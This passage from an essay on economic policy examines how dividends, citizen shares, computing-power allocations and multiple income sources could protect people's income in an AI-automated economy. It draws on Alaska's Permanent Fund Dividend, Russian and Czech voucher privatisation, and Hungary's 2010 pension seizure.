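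For more than thirty years, Alaska's legislature appropriated the amount the formula required. Payments varied with the markets, from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Over the same period, the state extended its 1989 exclusion of felons to some people with repeated lesser convictions, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. In 2004 it added military draft registration to the application.

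By 2016 Alaska's oil revenue had collapsed. The legislature still set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote but did not. Walker said the cut was needed to ensure future dividends, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

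State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, which would have left the governor nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a special purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund, not money coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

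The formula is still law, but legislators have usually paid less than it prescribes. The table includes occasional "energy relief" payments, which TaxSlayer Pro, a tax software company, lists separately for the years up to 2025.

| Year | Total per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | None |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None |
| 2017 | $1,100 | None |
| 2018 | $1,600 | None |
| 2019 | $1,606 | None |
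| 2020 | $992 | None |
| 2021 | $1,114 | None |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Alaska's largest payment came in 2022, an election year, though oil revenue was also unusually high. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest since the programme began (Sorrell, 2025, *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD*). In 2026 the formula would have paid about $3,800 (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). The governor asked for $2.366 billion for dividends, and the final budget provided $674 million (Alaska Legislative Finance Division, 2026, *Transaction Change Detail*).

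Popularity has kept the dividend in place but did not protect its size. Smith explains that Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and that an annual draw on the fund provides more than 60% of its general-purpose budget. A smaller dividend therefore helps to pay for schools and other services rather than enriching a small elite, but it works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. In 2026 people received about $2,600 less than under the formula, even with the energy relief. That is 13% of a $20,000 income and 1.3% of a $200,000 one. An income tax could have spared poorer residents, but it would have required a new law, whereas politicians could cut the dividend simply by approving less money.

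A uniform cut cannot be used to punish one critic, however. Alaska's equal dividend has been better at protecting residents from being singled out than at protecting them all from losing money. Losing money would be a much more serious danger in a post-labour economy than in Alaska, where most adults have other income, though voters might also fight harder for a payment that was all they had. A constitutional guarantee would have prevented the 2016 veto, but the state would have had to raise taxes, cut services or use up its savings.

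### Russia's vouchers

Individual shares don't depend on an annual budget vote, but people can sell them too early and too cheaply. In October 1992 Russia's government began offering every citizen, including children, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it.

Many Russians sold their vouchers. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, employers were paying wages late, few people could judge what a factory was worth, and the vouchers had an expiry date. Within months, some people were selling theirs for less than half of face value. Others handed theirs to investment funds that later disappeared with the money. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, calculated that at voucher auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion,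 roughly as much as one large American food company.

The vouchers were only one reason ownership became so concentrated. At most companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms, and a few bankers acquired some of the largest oil and metals companies through separate deals that began in 1995. But Russia's experience still shows that a right to sell is worth least to people who need money urgently. If Marta had shares worth $300,000 that paid her $1,500 a month, and sold a third of them for half their value to cover an emergency, she would get $50,000 and her income would permanently fall to $1,000 a month.

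### Limits on sale

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of universal basic capital, because inequality would otherwise return. Trammell and Ho add that concentrated ownership could harm everybody else, since the richest people might use automated drones to gain political power. By that argument, Marta's neighbours benefit if she keeps her shares, much as they benefit if she gets vaccinated.

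A limit on sale also prevents an owner from turning her shares into cash and leaving. Somebody then has to decide whether illness or debt justifies an exception, and if that person is an official, she again depends on an official's judgement. Alaska's dividend has a similar restriction. Since 1989 residents have been able to sign their dividends over only to government agencies, which protects them from moneylenders but not from the state.

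Limits on trading don't stop fund managers from stealing, either. Czechs could not trade the vouchers they received in the early 1990s, but most people handed them to investment funds, and some managers stripped the funds' assets. A Czech court later tried Viktor Kožený, who had founded the best-known group of funds, in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

A limit on selling capital need not give officials any discretion. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples partly by giving them shares in new Native-owned corporations. Shareholders can vote and leave their shares to their children, but they can't sell them. Congress had meant to lift the ban after twenty years, but it later decided to keep the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to end it. One weakness is that people born after 1971 did not automatically get shares, although some corporations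 have voted to issue them.

A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares. Trammell and Ho give two further reasons why it might not: people may save too little, and a large fund may invest more cheaply. Still, someone who saved $150 a month for twenty years at a 5% return would have about $62,000, enough to provide roughly $260 a month. That only works if the payment is large enough to save from and, unlike the money on Marta's card in the third scheme, can be saved.

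### Frozen accounts and taxes

Most shareholders have only an entry in a broker's records. The broker usually holds the shares through a central depository, and the company's register may not list the investor. Either the broker or the depository can block the investor's access to the shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European depositories stopped dealing with their Russian counterpart. Large numbers of ordinary Russian investors could no longer sell their foreign shares or collect dividends, although no sanctions named them personally.

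A government that provides part of people's income can get them to give up their capital by threatening to withhold that income. In late 2010 Hungary's government told people with private pension accounts that they would lose rights to a state pension unless they moved their savings to the state. About 97% of them did so, and the state gained roughly $14 billion. The accounts were private property, but most of the owners also needed the state pension.

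A government can take most of the income from capital through taxation, without seizing the capital itself. If Marta's shares pay $1,500 a month in dividends and the tax on dividends rises from 20% to 80%, her income from them falls from $1,200 to $300, though she still owns them. An American government would owe her compensation if it took the shares, but normally not if it raised the tax.

A citizen would be safer if she held the same kind of shares as rich investors. A government then couldn't tax her dividends heavily without doing the same to theirs, and they would have the money and lawyers to resist. Special "citizen shares" would lack this protection, because a government could tax or cancel them without affecting other shares.

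A government can raise the same revenue by owning a stake in AI capital as by taxing its profits. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, treats a public stake and an equivalent tax as interchangeable. In that model, with a public share of 15%, AI would have to be five or six times as productive as earlier automation to fund a UBI worth 11% of output. With a share of about 33%, it would have to be about three times as productive.

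*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likewise finds that individual capital and a UBI funded by capital taxes can produce the same distribution of income after tax. The UBI would be harder to sustain, though. Individual holdings grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a UBI keeps up only if its formula links it to capital income. The tax also gives capital owners reasons to hide profits, move abroad and lobby for the UBI to grow more slowly than their own incomes.

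### Shares in AI companies and computing power

The choice of asset matters too. Shares in AI companies could insure someone whose job is at risk, since they should gain value if AI takes her wage. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* presents a model in which AI software eventually earns almost nothing, because anyone with enough hardware can run more of it. After full automation in this model, nearly all income goes to scarce physical capital, such as computers and robots. People who owned shares only in software companies might then do well for some years and badly afterwards. The model is deliberately simple, and a monopoly could keep software profitable for much longer. With an index fund that covers the whole economy, people would not have to guess which assets will stay profitable.

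One proposal discussed in the same paper would have the state limit the number of new robots and computers, sell permits to build them, and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, so the permit charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. However, citizens would not own the computers. They would receive a UBI funded by a kind of capital tax.

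Sam Altman has suggested giving each person a slice of computing power to use, sell or donate. The slice's value would depend on how the law defined it. If Marta received 1,000 hours a month at $1.50 an hour, she could sell them for $1,500. If the price fell by 30% a year, the same hours would sell for about $250 a month after five years. A fixed percentage of the country's total capacity would hold its value better as capacity grew.

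Most people given computing power would have to sell it to buy food, and if only a few AI companies were buying, those companies could push the price down. The machines would also be in someone else's building. If the operator suspended a recipient's access for breaking its terms of use, it would be imposing a behavioural condition, even though the recipient had formally been given property.

Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns real equipment and has a device to shut it down. In the earlier bargaining example, the payer could produce 95 units without citizens' help, which left citizens with 2.5. If citizens could switch off machines that made 40 of those units, the payer could produce only 55 alone, and an equal split of the gain from agreement would give citizens 22.5. The switches would replace some of the power of a strike, but they would also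 let hackers or a small angry group cut off a hospital's electricity. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks and use the idea mainly to illustrate what direct control would mean.

### Independent sources of income

Owning capital raises Marta's fallback only if the income from it continues while she is in dispute with whoever else pays her. Having several payers may be a simpler way to achieve this. For example, she could receive $500 a month from each of three sources: the national government, a regional fund and her own shares. If each source had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, she would have about a 6% chance of losing at least one, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of losing all three.

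The amounts matter as much as the number of payers. If Marta needs $1,000 a month to get by, she can lose any one of the three payments and still manage. If she needs $1,200, losing any one leaves her short, so splitting her income has given three payers power over her instead of one. The sources must also be independent in practice. If the national government controlled the regional fund and could order banks to freeze her shares, it could stop all three payments on the same day.

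By this standard, a public fund amounts to a transfer if parliament decides each year how much to pay out. So do shares that Marta can't sell, in an account that a ministry controls. Ordinary shares would protect her better if she could sell them, held some of them abroad, and held the same kind as wealthy investors. She would still depend on courts and custodians to recognise her as the owner. But the shares would help even if they provided only part of her income. If $700 of her $1,500 came from shares that the government could not easily reach, a minister could threaten to take away at most $800.
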